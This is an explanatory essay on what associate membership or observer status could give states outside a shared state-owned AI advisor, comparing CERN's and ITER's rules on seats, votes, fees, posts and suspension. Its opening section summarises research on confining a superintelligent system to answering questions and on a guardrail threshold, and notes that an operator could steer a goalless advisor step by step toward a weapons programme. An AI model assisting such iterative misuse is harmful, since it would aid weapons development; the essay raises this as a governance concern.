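# Associate membership and observer status for states outside an AI advisor consortium

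## What an AI advisor consortium is and what standing an outside state could have

An AI advisor consortium is a group of states that jointly owns and governs an AI advisor. The advisor is an AI system, more capable than human experts, that answers questions but does not act in the world itself. No such consortium exists, and as of December 2026 private companies own and run the strongest AI models. If states did form one, most governments would probably start outside it, and the members would have to decide what to offer them. They could offer nothing, or a standing short of full membership, such as associate membership or an observer seat. Such a standing typically brings some information, perhaps some posts for the state's nationals and a chance to speak, but no vote.

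The rights to receive information, attend, speak or propose, without voting, can be called partial voice. An outside state is any state that is not a full member, whatever lesser standing it holds. International bodies have long given outside states partial voice. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, has associate members. The UN General Assembly and the Arctic Council admit observers, and the Antarctic Treaty has parties that cannot vote. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein apply much of European Union law through the European Economic Area without voting on it. ITER, the fusion project in France, has no middle tier. Nobody has yet tried these arrangements with a shared AI, so the record of these bodies is the closest thing to evidence of what partial voice would be worth.

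### An AI that only answers questions

The technical literature calls an AI advisor an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were looking for a way to make a superintelligent system safe, because one with flawed goals would have great power to steer the future by them. Confining the system to answering questions seemed easier than getting its goals right, but still difficult, and much of the paper examines methods of control and the problems with each.

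The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since led work on Scientist AI, a question-answering AI that would have no goals to contain (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly. Scientists could use it to speed up research, including research on safer AI, and developers could use it to check actions that other AI systems propose.

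*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work in three stages. First, software turns source material into statements and marks each as a direct observation or a claim somebody made, so that "the ministry announced a good harvest" is not recorded as "the harvest was good". Next, a predictor learns to estimate the Bayesian posterior, *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*), which is the probability a consistent reasoner would give a statement *y* in a context *x* after starting from some prior beliefs and taking in the dataset *D*. Training never rewards an answer for what happens once people act on it, and the designers expect this to keep the system from acquiring a stake in outcomes. Finally, a guardrail estimates how much giving the answer would raise the risk of specified harms compared with staying silent, and withholds the answer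 if the increase is too large.

That last stage contains a political decision. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and blocks an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, α. If an answer would raise the chance of some listed harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3. The guardrail would block that answer with α set at 2 but release it with α set at 3. In a consortium, the governing body or officials answerable to it would choose both α and the list of harms, since the mathematics determines neither.

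The design also does not restrict how its owners use it. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their safety argument any harm done by people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor. The 2025 paper had already described how easy such misuse would be. An operator asks what to do next in pursuit of a goal, does it, reports the result, and asks again. An AI advisor with no aims of its own could still guide a weapons programme this way, so it is up to whoever governs it to decide who may ask it questions and for what purpose.

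Even the technical part is unfinished. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the first stage but no completed algorithm, and the leading companies have been putting more effort into agents, which plan and act, than into systems that only answer questions.

### Why states might share one

The plainest reason for a consortium is cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the cost of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computing cluster behind it from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These figures are extrapolated from past trends, and the memo cautions about their reliability. Whatever the exact figures, training is the natural cost to split, because it stays the same however many countries later use the model, whereas the cost of running the model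 grows with use. Few states could pay for training alone. By the memo's count, in October 2025 the United States had computing capacity equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined.

The second reason is distrust of foreign AI systems. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". A state that adopts American or Chinese systems exposes its data, accepts values that others built in, and can lose the service. A state that avoids these systems may fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues propose part-ownership because an owner has guaranteed access. They advocate a joint project among mid-sized economies, so they have a reason to emphasize the drawbacks of both alternatives, but the service cut-off they warned of in November 2025 did happen, in one form, seven months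 later.

Some proposals are motivated by safety. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries favours increasingly autonomous and dangerous systems, and that only global coordination can stop it. A joint project could be one form of coordination. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a consortium with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI.

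None of this has a direct precedent, as the *Blueprint* memo acknowledges in a note. An outside state with a complaint against a consortium would have to take it to the consortium itself, because there is no wider body to turn to. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles but no comprehensive and representative global framework, and only a few states that take part continuously in the most significant collaborations.

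### What exclusion would cost

Consortium members would know more than outside states, and know it sooner. This has already happened on a small scale with software flaws. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, limited a preview of its Mythos model to roughly 200 organisations after the model had identified thousands of vulnerabilities, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Organisations with the preview could look for flaws in their own systems, while others might be running the same software unaware that it had the same flaws. A consortium's members would have a similar lead in every field the AI advisor covered.

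Member states would also negotiate better. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe is supposed to model other parties' planning and deception without engaging in either. A trade ministry could use such a tool to estimate what tariff the other side would accept, while the other side, lacking the tool, could not do the same. Any estimate of how much this would help is guesswork. Bengio and colleagues, writing in 2025 mainly about bargains between humans and AI, observed that agreements hold when neither party is sure of winning a conflict, and that large imbalances of power between human groups have usually ended badly for the weaker one. If an AI advisor produced an imbalance on that scale, outside states would have reason to fear harms well beyond worse trade terms.

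The least obvious disadvantage is that members would control which questions get answered and when, because they would set the guardrail, the list of harms and the queue. For example, a state downstream of a member's planned dam might want to know how the dam would affect its harvests. The members might class the question as a security matter, or leave it at the bottom of the queue until the dam was built. Either decision could harm the downstream state without the members falsifying any answers.

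Outsiders would arguably fare better under a consortium than under one dominant country. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a single state faces few internal obstacles to withholding a technology, while partners with differing interests find a blanket refusal harder to maintain. One member may have an ally, a customer or a neighbour among the outsiders. But partners can also agree to exclude outsiders. Under the MAGIC proposal, members would impose export controls on AI chips against states that did not sign.

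### The ladder of standing

There are several kinds of standing between ownership and exclusion. Organisations use the titles loosely, and one body's "associate" may have fewer rights than another's "observer", so it helps to define each title by what the standing includes.

| Standing | What the state contributes | Vote | Partial voice | Use of the AI advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | A full share of the costs | Yes | Has full voice | By right, under rules it helps to set |
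| Associate member | A reduced share | No | Yes, usually including the right to speak | Reduced, on agreed terms |
| Observer | Usually nothing | No | Attends some meetings and may be able to speak | None from the seat alone |
| Cooperation partner | Whatever a technical agreement specifies | No | No place in the governing body | Whatever the agreement specifies |
| Mere user | A fee, or nothing | No | None | For as long as the owners allow it |

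The forms of standing are ranked by a state's place in the governing body, and their benefits may not follow the same order. A cooperation partner with a well-drafted technical agreement might put far more questions to the AI advisor than an observer does.

A vote, partial voice and access to the output therefore need separate treatment. A vote counts towards the decision and, where the rules require unanimity, can block it. Partial voice lets a state try to persuade those who decide, but gives it no part in the decision itself. Access means the use of what the organisation produces. For an AI advisor, that could be the right to submit questions, the right to read answers that others obtained, or only the chance to buy a medicine that a member's firm developed from an answer. A state may have any of the three without the others. For example, even a full member could vote on the budget every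 year but have no staff with the security clearance to submit a question.

For a poor country with a failing water supply, access might well be worth more than a vote, particularly if it would be one vote among twenty, but access can be hard to keep. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, Americans included. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern behind the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

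Access came back along national lines. Constantin reported that some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, never lost the Mythos preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions got access next. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The episode lasted less than three weeks and the stated motive was security, so it is weak evidence that a government would use access as a weapon. It is fairly good evidence that those who only use a model have no say in decisions about their access, since neither ENISA nor any other foreign customer had a seat in the body that made this one.

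### Exit, voice and six questions

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) introduced the standard terms for this predicament. People dissatisfied with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Managers have more reason to listen to a complaint from somebody who could credibly threaten to leave.

For an outside state, exit means building its own AI system, joining a rival body or staying out. How good these options are depends on how far the next-best AI trails the consortium's. Abecassis and colleagues grant that openly released models may be adequate for many commercial purposes, with some only about three months behind the leaders in certain capabilities. They expect the gap to widen as security agencies press developers not to release the most capable models. If they are right, the states that most need a voice in the consortium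 will also have the weakest alternatives to use as leverage. If open models keep pace, an observer seat will matter less, and members may have to offer more to attract outside states.

Titles reveal little about any of this. Six questions, put to each organisation in turn, get at what outsiders actually receive.

1. What do outsiders learn? Published minutes are worth something, but governing bodies often do their real business in closed session, which only full members and invited officials attend. With an AI advisor, the most sensitive document might be the log of what the members have been asking.

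2. Can they speak, and can they shape the agenda? A state that may comment on a proposal is worse placed than one that may table its own, and both depend on whether the members settled the matter before the meeting opened.

3. Which posts can their nationals hold? An engineer who tests the guardrail will understand it in a way that no diplomat at the back of the room can.

4. What do they pay, and what do they get back? Part of the answer is industrial return, the value of the contracts a state's firms win from the organisation compared with what the state pays in.

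5. Can they use the output? It matters whether a state has this by right or by favour, and whether it can put its own questions or must make do with answers to other people's.

6. How do they move up, move down or face suspension? The rules may set a timetable for promotion to full membership, or leave it to the members' goodwill. They may also require notice, reasons and a vote before a state loses its standing. Anthropic's foreign customers had no such protection, and lost both models on the day the letter arrived.

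## CERN: associate members with a seat but no vote

CERN has every form of standing from full member to cooperation partner and publishes most of the rules for each, which makes it possible to answer the six questions in unusual detail. Twelve states founded it under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) to run a shared particle-physics laboratory at Geneva. Its main machine is now the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an underground ring in which beams of particles collide. A Council makes the important decisions, and each member state has one vote on it. Some proposals for a shared AI project copy CERN's tiers.

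### How associate membership came about

CERN began as a European organisation, and for half a century states outside Europe had few ways to join. In 2008, as particle physics became more global, the Council set up a working group to reconsider who could belong. It unanimously adopted the group's recommendations in June 2010 (CERN 2010). CERN's *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Session of Council* (2010) records that the Council opened full membership to states anywhere in the world and created associate membership, which was also open worldwide. The Council abolished two older titles, one for candidate members and one for non-European associates. It also planned to phase out observer status for states gradually, so that existing observers had time to negotiate a different arrangement.

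CERN describes two forms of associate membership. Regular associate membership lasts indefinitely, while the other form is a stage before full membership and normally lasts two to five years. Emmanuel Tsesmelis, who runs CERN's relations with associates and non-members, explained in *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (2017) that a state must spend at least two years in this stage before the Council can make it a full member. The criteria for full membership include an established particle-physics community, a sufficiently developed industry and a government willing to pay for basic research over the long term.

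In September 2019 the Council revised the plan to phase out observer states and kept the status for countries that make "substantial contributions" to a major project, according to Tsesmelis (2019), in *News from CERN International Relations*. For the High-Luminosity LHC, the next phase of the collider, the minimum was 25 million Swiss francs. The status expires when the project's construction and operation end, unless the state has contributed as much to another project that is still going. Unlike most observers elsewhere, a state gets its seat at CERN by helping to build a machine. The most likely reason for the change is that the United States and Japan, both large contributors, had not taken up associate membership and CERN did not want to lose them.

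Becoming an associate takes a year or two, and the applicant has little to negotiate. Ireland applied in November 2023, and CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of Ireland as an Associate Member State* (2025) describes what followed. The Council appointed a fact-finding task force, which reported a year later that Ireland met the criteria. The Council then authorised the Director-General, who manages the laboratory, to send Ireland a draft agreement based on standard terms it had approved in 2019. Ireland accepted the agreement and its fee in March 2025, and the Council admitted it three weeks later, subject to ratification. Chile went through the same steps in nineteen months, according to CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Chile* (2025), and then needed another year to ratify. CERN and each applicant settled the fee individually, within limits, but the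 rights were largely standard.

### Who holds which status

The current holders, from CERN's *Our Member States* as it stood in September 2026, are these.

| Status | Holders |
|---|---|
| Full member (25) | Founders: United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium, Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Greece. Joined between 1959 and 1999: Spain, Portugal, Austria, Finland, Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria, Slovakia, Czech Republic. Joined since 2010: Slovenia, Estonia, Serbia, Romania, Israel |
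| Associate member (11) | Brazil, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Pakistan, Türkiye, Ukraine |
| Observer | United States (for the LHC and the High-Luminosity LHC), Japan (for the LHC only), European Union, UNESCO; the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research is under suspension |
| Cooperation partner (45) | Among others Canada, China, South Africa, South Korea, and both observer states |

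A state can hold two of these statuses at once. The United States and Japan observe the Council and, like China and Canada, do physics at CERN under cooperation agreements. Japan's observer status is expected to end sooner than that of the United States, because under the 2019 policy it should lapse when the LHC project ends unless Japan contributes enough to something else.

Nearly all the associates are regular associate members. In February 2026, Cernipedia's *CERN Associate Member States* listed only Cyprus as being in the stage before full membership, and Cyprus was already leaving that stage.

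### Three kinds of Council session

The CERN Council meets in open, restricted and closed sessions. Its rules of procedure, which took effect on 1 July 2023, set out who may attend each (CERN, 2023). Anyone may attend open sessions, including associates and observers, so the useful part of an observer state's right is permission to speak, which the Council agreed to in 2019.

Associates get most of the benefit of their status in the restricted session. They attend all of it, and each may bring one adviser, as a full member may. Observer states attend only for the items that the Council has agreed to open to them, which under the 2019 policy are those about the project they helped to pay for. The American representative can therefore attend a discussion of delays to the High-Luminosity LHC but not one about the pension fund. Observer organisations such as the European Union attend the restricted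 session only if the President of the Council invites them.

Only the members' delegates, the Council's officers, senior management and the chairs of three committees have a right to attend closed sessions. Associates and observers can attend only if the President invites them. According to published papers, the members used a closed session in June 2010 to extend a vice-president's term and the auditors' mandate, and another in March 2025 to admit Ireland, Chile and Cyprus as associates. They considered the draft budget for 2011 and the medium-term plan in restricted session instead, and CERN's *Final Budget of the Organization for the sixty-fifth financial year 2019* (2018) also went to a restricted session. An associate can thus follow most of the discussion about what CERN does and what it costs, but has no right to be present when the members choose who runs the laboratory or decide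 the associate's own status.

Associate members in the stage before membership are regular participants in the open and restricted meetings on the European Strategy for Particle Physics, the long-term plan for the field. Other associate members and observers attend as standing invitees.

### Documents, agenda and the powers of members

Every paper is first a confidential working document, which the secretariat sends only to those who may attend the session concerned. The Council later classes it as public, restricted or confidential. Papers on relations with particular states, papers on appointments and the minutes of closed sessions normally become confidential. Even members get little record of closed sessions, since the minutes normally give conclusions without saying who argued what. The minutes of restricted sessions, which associates receive, give the substance of each statement in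 any discussion that led to a decision.

Associates, like everyone else attending, receive the agenda at least 21 days before an ordinary session and the papers at least 14 days before. The President may allow late papers in exceptional circumstances. If a decision cannot wait for the next session, the papers must arrive a week ahead unless every member agrees to waive the deadline. Associates have no say in waiving these deadlines.

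The Council's President draws up the agenda in consultation with the Director-General, after discussing it with the two vice-presidents and the chairs of the finance and scientific policy committees. The members elect the President and vice-presidents, normally from among their own delegates. Agenda items come from the Director-General, the committees, the working groups and earlier Council decisions. An outside state has no right to add an item. A member can move to add one, and if another member seconds the motion, a simple majority decides. In exceptional circumstances, any five members can call an extra session.

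The other formal powers also belong to members alone.

| | Full member | Associate member | Observer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open session | Attends | Attends | Attends |
| Restricted session | Attends | Attends | Attends for agreed items only |
| Closed session | Attends | Only if the President invites it | Only if the President invites it |
| Papers before a session | For all sessions | For open and restricted sessions | For the items it may attend |
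| Ask for a Council paper | Yes, a month ahead | No | No |
| Propose or second an amendment | Yes | No | No |
| Move to postpone, refer back or adjourn | Yes | No | No |
| Vote | Yes | No | No |
| Block a consensus | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the Director-General proposed to redefine a research programme on which Indian physicists depend. India's representatives would receive the agenda three weeks before the restricted session and the proposal about a week later. They could lobby other governments and, if the President gave them the floor, speak. They could not ask for a paper setting out an alternative. To change a line of the proposal, they would need one member to submit an amendment in writing 48 hours before the session and a second member to support it. On a literal reading of the rules, only the members' delegates receive amendments in advance, so India might first see other amendments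 in the meeting itself. Under the Convention, redefining a programme requires the support of two-thirds of all the members, currently 17 of 25, so India would have to persuade nine members to withhold their support to block the proposal.

That may overstate how much the vote matters from day to day. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, most decisions need only a simple majority, but in practice the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. An associate may therefore not have to win over nine members, because one sympathetic member with a serious objection might be enough to reopen the question. But this practice protects members more than associates. The rules define consensus as general support with no member state objecting, so the Council can reach a consensus even if all eleven associates object.

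Associates may attend the Finance Committee, whose positive recommendation certain proposals need. Without one, the Council discusses the proposal and sends it back, and can vote only after the committee has considered it again. The Scientific Policy Committee recommends what research CERN should do. The Council appoints that committee's members for scientific eminence without regard to nationality, and some come from states outside CERN altogether. A Brazilian or Japanese physicist on the committee can have more influence over the research than an associate's diplomat has in the Council.

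### What associates pay

Under the Convention, the Council sets the scale of full members' contributions every three years, based on each state's average net national income over the latest three years for which figures are available. CERN calculates what an associate would pay as a full member and charges a fraction of that amount. According to Tsesmelis in 2017, a regular associate pays at least 10 per cent, while a state in the stage before membership starts at no less than 25 per cent and pays more each year at an agreed rate. Neither may pay less than 1 million Swiss francs a year.

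The minimum fee for a regular associate is 10% of its theoretical full contribution or 1 million francs, whichever is larger. For a state entering the pre-membership stage, it is 25% of that contribution or 1 million francs, whichever is larger.

A large economy with a theoretical contribution of 60 million francs would pay at least 6 million as a regular associate. It would start at 15 million in the pre-membership stage and pay the full 60 million as a member. Regular associate status would therefore save it up to 54 million francs, and each step toward full membership would be expensive.

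For a small economy with a theoretical contribution of 5 million francs, 10 per cent would be 500,000, so the floor applies and the state pays 1 million, or 20 per cent of a full contribution. Relative to its income, it pays twice as much as the large economy for the same rights. In the pre-membership stage it would start at 1.25 million. If its theoretical contribution were below 4 million, both forms would start at the 1 million floor, and the state would at first have no financial reason to prefer the form that does not lead to a vote.

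These are minimums, and CERN and the applicant agree on the actual sum. The minimums may have changed since 2017, because CERN's *Council WG Review Geographical Enlargement Policy* (2019) lists minimum contributions on the agenda of the group that reviewed the policy. Associates have no vote on later changes to their fee. The members adopt each budget by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The 2019 budget raised the regular contributions of both members and associates by 1.83 per cent, under a principle that the Council had approved in 2012, before any of today's associates had joined.

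The Convention also requires a new full member to make a special contribution towards equipment that the others have already paid for, and the money reduces the existing members' bills. A consortium that had spent tens of billions on training an AI advisor could adopt the same rule. The entry fee would then rise with every training run, and a state that had stayed out for a few years might no longer be able to afford to join.

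### Posts and contracts

Associates pay less than members, and CERN limits what they get back. According to Tsesmelis, their nationals can apply for fellowships and for staff contracts of limited duration. Among associates, only nationals of states in the pre-membership stage can get indefinite contracts, which let staff stay long enough to move into management, and then only in exceptional and well-justified cases. CERN also caps the number of nationals it appoints from each associate state, based on that state's share of the budget. Firms in associate states can bid for CERN contracts, but a similar cap limits the total value they may win, and so the country's industrial return.

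CERN's budget in 2019 was about 1,200 million francs, and CERN (2020) counted 2,660 staff at the end of that year. If the staff ceiling were strictly proportional to contributions, the large economy paying 6 million, or 0.5 per cent of the budget, could have about 13 people on the staff, and the small one paying 1 million could have two. The actual ceiling only has to take account of the state's share, so the true numbers may differ, but an associate paying close to the minimum will still have few people on the staff.

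Access to posts is one of the clearest benefits of associate status. CERN's personnel statistics count associates together with full members, and at the end of 2019 these states, which all paid into the budget, supplied 514 of the laboratory's 520 students, trainees and apprentices. Visiting research was open to anyone with a suitable experiment, and 4,353 of the 12,428 visiting researchers came from states that were neither members nor associates.

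CERN's staff regulations require the Director-General to strive for as fair a distribution of posts as possible among nationals of member and associate states, so both kinds of state can complain if they think they are getting too few. Members can also use their votes as leverage. *The shift to Conscious hiring at CERN* (Purvis, 2024), a presentation on recruitment, quotes a warning from Fabiola Gianotti, then the Director-General, that several under-represented members had told the Council their support for the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the LHC, might depend on getting more staff posts. An associate has no vote on the collider to withhold, though it could threaten to withhold its money.

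### Who uses the laboratory

Governing status does not determine who can use CERN. The user figures for the end of 2024 differ sharply from a ranking with full members first, associates second and observers well behind. CERN (2025) counted users, meaning visiting scientists, by the location of their home institutes.

| Status at the time | Users | Largest contingents |
|---|---|---|
| Full members | 7,704 | Italy 1,657; Germany 1,260; United Kingdom 1,029 |
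| Observer states | 2,330 | United States 2,101; Japan 229 |
| Cooperation partners and others | 1,770 | China 472; Joint Institute for Nuclear Research 305; Canada 203 |
| Associate members | 602 | India 158; Türkiye 151; Brazil 141 |

The United States had more users than any full member and three and a half times as many as all the associates together. China, which had no place in the Council, had more than Spain. Pakistan had 35 users after nearly a decade as an associate, while Estonia, whose vote equals Germany's, had 27. A country can therefore make heavy use of the laboratory without associate status. These numbers do not show that the status fails to attract users, because countries differ greatly in how many particle physicists they have.

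Governments and physicists deal with CERN under separate agreements. CERN builds the accelerators but pays only part of the cost of the experiments, which are run by international teams of institutes. The institutes and their funding agencies sign memoranda of understanding with CERN that set out the money and equipment each partner will supply. A university in Ohio can therefore join an experiment by building part of a detector, whatever the US government's status in the Council.

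Chile has cooperated with CERN since 1991, and its institutes were already working on three of the four big LHC experiments when it became an associate member on 2 April 2026. Chile could now send representatives to the Council and its two main committees, Chileans could apply for limited-duration posts and graduate programmes, and Chilean firms could bid for contracts (CERN, 2026). CERN called this a significant deepening of relations, but it probably changed very little for Chilean physicists analysing collisions.

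A country whose scientists can already use CERN's machine has less reason to help pay for it. As part of its response to this problem, the Council told CERN's management in 2019 to seek a "fair share" of running costs from non-members with many users. Associate membership is partly a way to get such countries to contribute.

An AI advisor consortium would be in a stronger position than CERN to charge outside states, because it could refuse to answer them. CERN cannot easily withhold its results, since its Convention requires it to publish them or make them generally available and bars it from military work. An outside state therefore loses little of the physics by having no vote. A consortium would have to choose to adopt similar rules, and its members would have strong reasons not to, since many of the answers they most wanted would be about weapons, rivals and markets. The success of American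 physicists at CERN, where the United States has no vote, is therefore poor evidence that the United States or any other state would be content with observer status in a body that kept its output secret.

### Moving up, down and out

Some states have become full members. Charlotte Warakaulle, CERN's director for international relations, wrote in 2025 that Israel, Romania, Serbia and Estonia had joined since 2010. Israel, previously an observer, expressed interest in membership in 2008 and became a full member in January 2014. Slovenia signed its association agreement in December 2016, spent several years in the pre-membership stage and became the 25th member in 2025. Estonia was quicker, going from applicant in 2019 to member in 2024.

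None of the states that entered as regular associates has become a full member. Türkiye and Pakistan have been associates since 2015, Ukraine since 2016 and India since 2017. Some of them may be satisfied with that status, given the cost of full membership. But for a state that wants a vote, the choice between the two forms of association matters far more than their shared title suggests.

Lithuania is now testing whether a regular associate can become a full member. It became an associate in 2018, and its government's programme includes full membership. Council president Costas Fountas went to Vilnius in October 2026 to discuss it with the country's leaders, according to Lrytas' *Lietuvoje lankosi CERN tarybos pirmininkas* (2026). Lithuania's education and science ministry argued that the country's scientific and technological potential had grown markedly during almost a decade of association,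 and that it was ready to take on a full member's responsibilities and help strengthen Europe's scientific and industrial competitiveness. The ministry did not publicly complain about lacking a vote. Lithuania already has what CERN's official account presents as the benefits of association, including student places and the right to bid for contracts, so full membership would add a share in decisions, an end to the associate's ceilings, and prestige. Under the rules as written, it would first have to spend at least two years in the pre-membership stage, paying two and a half times the minimum fraction it pays now.

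Cyprus moved the other way, from the pre-membership stage to regular associate membership. It had applied for full membership in June 2009 and entered the pre-membership stage in April 2016. According to CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025), the Council granted Cyprus an extra year before a task force visited in March 2022. The task force reported in June 2023 that Cyprus had met its obligations and most of the criteria, but that its particle-physics community was still too small and needed more money before membership would benefit either side. The rules did not yet allow a state in the pre-membership stage to become a regular associate, so in October 2023 the Council permitted this if the state agreed and the circumstances justified it. Cyprus asked to make the change the following March, and the Council approved the request within weeks.

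Cyprus's parliament ratified the new status in July 2026 by 48 votes to none (Νεοφύτου, 2026, *Η Βουλή κύρωσε συμφωνίες για νέο καθεστώς της Κύπρου ως Συνδεδεμένου Μέλους*). The country had applied for a vote seventeen years earlier and settled for a permanent seat without one. The demotion was gentle, since Cyprus had a long trial, was given a reason, consented to the change and kept participating throughout. Promotion can also take longer than planned, as the trial stage normally lasts two to five years and Cyprus's had lasted ten.

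Suspension can be much faster. On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status. On 25 March it also suspended the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation at Dubna, near Moscow, which had been an observer on a reciprocal basis. *CERN International Relations Update* (Tsesmelis, 2024) still listed Russia as a suspended observer in November 2024. By September 2026 CERN's list of observers no longer included Russia.

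Full members have more protection. A member automatically loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed the contributions due for the current and preceding years combined, and automatically regains it after paying enough of the debt. Expelling a member for failing to meet its obligations takes a vote of two-thirds of all members. The current rules of procedure require the same majority to grant observer status but have no procedure for suspending it. A simple majority of those voting is enough when no special majority is required, so on a plain reading it could suspend an observer without notice or a hearing. Associates are probably safer than observers, since each has a signed agreement with CERN.

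An institution could lose its seat and still have users at the laboratory. At the end of 2024, almost three years after its suspension, JINR still had 305 users at CERN, nearly twice as many as any associate member. The same figures have no entry for Russia's own institutes.

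## ITER: seven members and no middle tier

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has no equivalent of CERN's associate membership. Seven members share the votes, and every other state must negotiate separately for whatever it wants from the project. ITER is a closer model than CERN for an AI advisor consortium in two respects. Its members include the United States, China and Russia, and they hope that what they learn will have commercial value.

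### The members, their shares and their votes

The other members are India, Japan, South Korea and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, through which the EU takes part. All seven signed the founding treaty in Paris in November 2006, and the Official Journal of the European Union published it as the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, Europe covers 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six cover 9.1 per cent each. Members mostly deliver components, systems or buildings and pay little in cash, so a government can spend much of its share on its own country's firms.

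Joining as an eighth member would be expensive. EU auditors warned in October 2025 that the estimated cost of Europe's share had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power*, 2026). In the same proportions, a 9.1 per cent share would cost about €5 billion, but this is a rough guide because the same component can cost more in one country than another. The results are also a long way off. The machine was originally due to start in 2018, and fusion experiments with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, are now planned for 2035 (World Nuclear News, *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development*, 2026).

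Each member sends up to four representatives to the Council, which normally meets twice a year. The Council must be unanimous to appoint the Director-General, set the total budget, change the cost shares, cooperate with outsiders or admit a new member. On most other matters, including the annual budget and senior appointments, the members try to reach consensus and hold a weighted vote if they fail. The weights reflect contributions, and the members fix them unanimously in the Council's rules of procedure. If the weights matched the cost shares, Europe's vote would count five times as much as India's, and the two together would have more than half the total. But because admitting a new member requires unanimity, India could block it as easily as Europe could.

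Membership is also hard to end. Any member except Euratom, the host, may withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost. The treaty has no clause on expulsion. Russia remains a member despite EU sanctions, as Euronews reported in *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026). Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* attributes this to the lack of any power to expel members. CERN was able to suspend Russia, which was only an observer there.

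### What a non-member can and cannot obtain

The ITER Agreement gives members a long list of rights and outsiders almost none, although outsiders can negotiate for some of the same benefits.

| | Member | Cooperation partner | State with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council seat and vote | Yes | No | No |
| Published scientific results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licences to use ITER's inventions | By right | By negotiation, under rules that all members approve | No right to one |
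| Staff posts | Distribution takes account of its contribution | No reserved share | No reserved share |
| Supply contracts | Its firms can bid | Not normally | Not normally |

Article 10 requires ITER to publish its scientific results or otherwise make them widely available, after allowing reasonable time to protect any inventions. Scientists in non-member states such as Brazil can therefore expect to read the results, but the treaty's annex on intellectual property reserves for members much of the know-how needed to build a power plant. When ITER's own staff invent something, every member receives a free and irrevocable licence to use it in fusion research. A member that invents something during the project must give the others a similar licence for publicly funded research. For commercial fusion, members may have to pay, but on terms at least as good as those offered to anyone else.

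Members may pass these licences on only within their own territory, so India could not decide on its own to give an ITER design to a laboratory in Bangladesh. Any licence to a firm or institute in a non-member country must follow rules that the Council has adopted unanimously. Licences also survive withdrawal, so a state that had joined, paid and left would have firmer rights to the technology than a partner that had helped from outside for decades.

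An AI advisor consortium could similarly publish some of the model's answers but keep the model itself, and the right to question it, for members. Outsiders would then get the science but miss most of the commercial and military advantage.

Under Article 7, the Director-General appoints staff based on their qualifications, while also considering the need to distribute posts adequately among the members in relation to their contributions. Members may also lend staff to ITER and send visiting researchers. The article does not bar other nationalities, but it gives a non-member government no grounds to complain that it has too few posts.

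Under Article 19, ITER may make cooperation agreements with non-member states, their institutes and other international organisations if the Council agrees unanimously. The Council settles the details case by case. In Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023), Laban Coblentz, ITER's head of communication, confirmed that there was no standard structure or financial contribution for these agreements. The news story calls such partners associate members, but they have none of the Council rights that CERN's associates have.

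Article 23 opens full membership to any state or international organisation. The applicant notifies the Director-General, who must inform the members at least six months before the Council decides. All seven members must agree, and the Council sets the conditions. The article contains no admission criteria, no fee scale and no trial stage like CERN's. Nobody has yet joined this way, and the members in 2026 are still the seven that signed in 2006.

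Both articles require unanimity, so every member must approve an exchange of experts with one laboratory, just as it must approve the admission of a new state. A state that asks for less may be more likely to win agreement.

### Cooperation agreements in place of a middle tier

ITER's earliest arrangement with a non-member state, a partnership with Monaco, had little to do with building the machine. According to ITER's *Status of Organization*, the partnership was signed in 2008 and renewed for ten years in 2018, and it gave two-year fellowships to five postdoctoral researchers at a time. It also provided for three international conferences.

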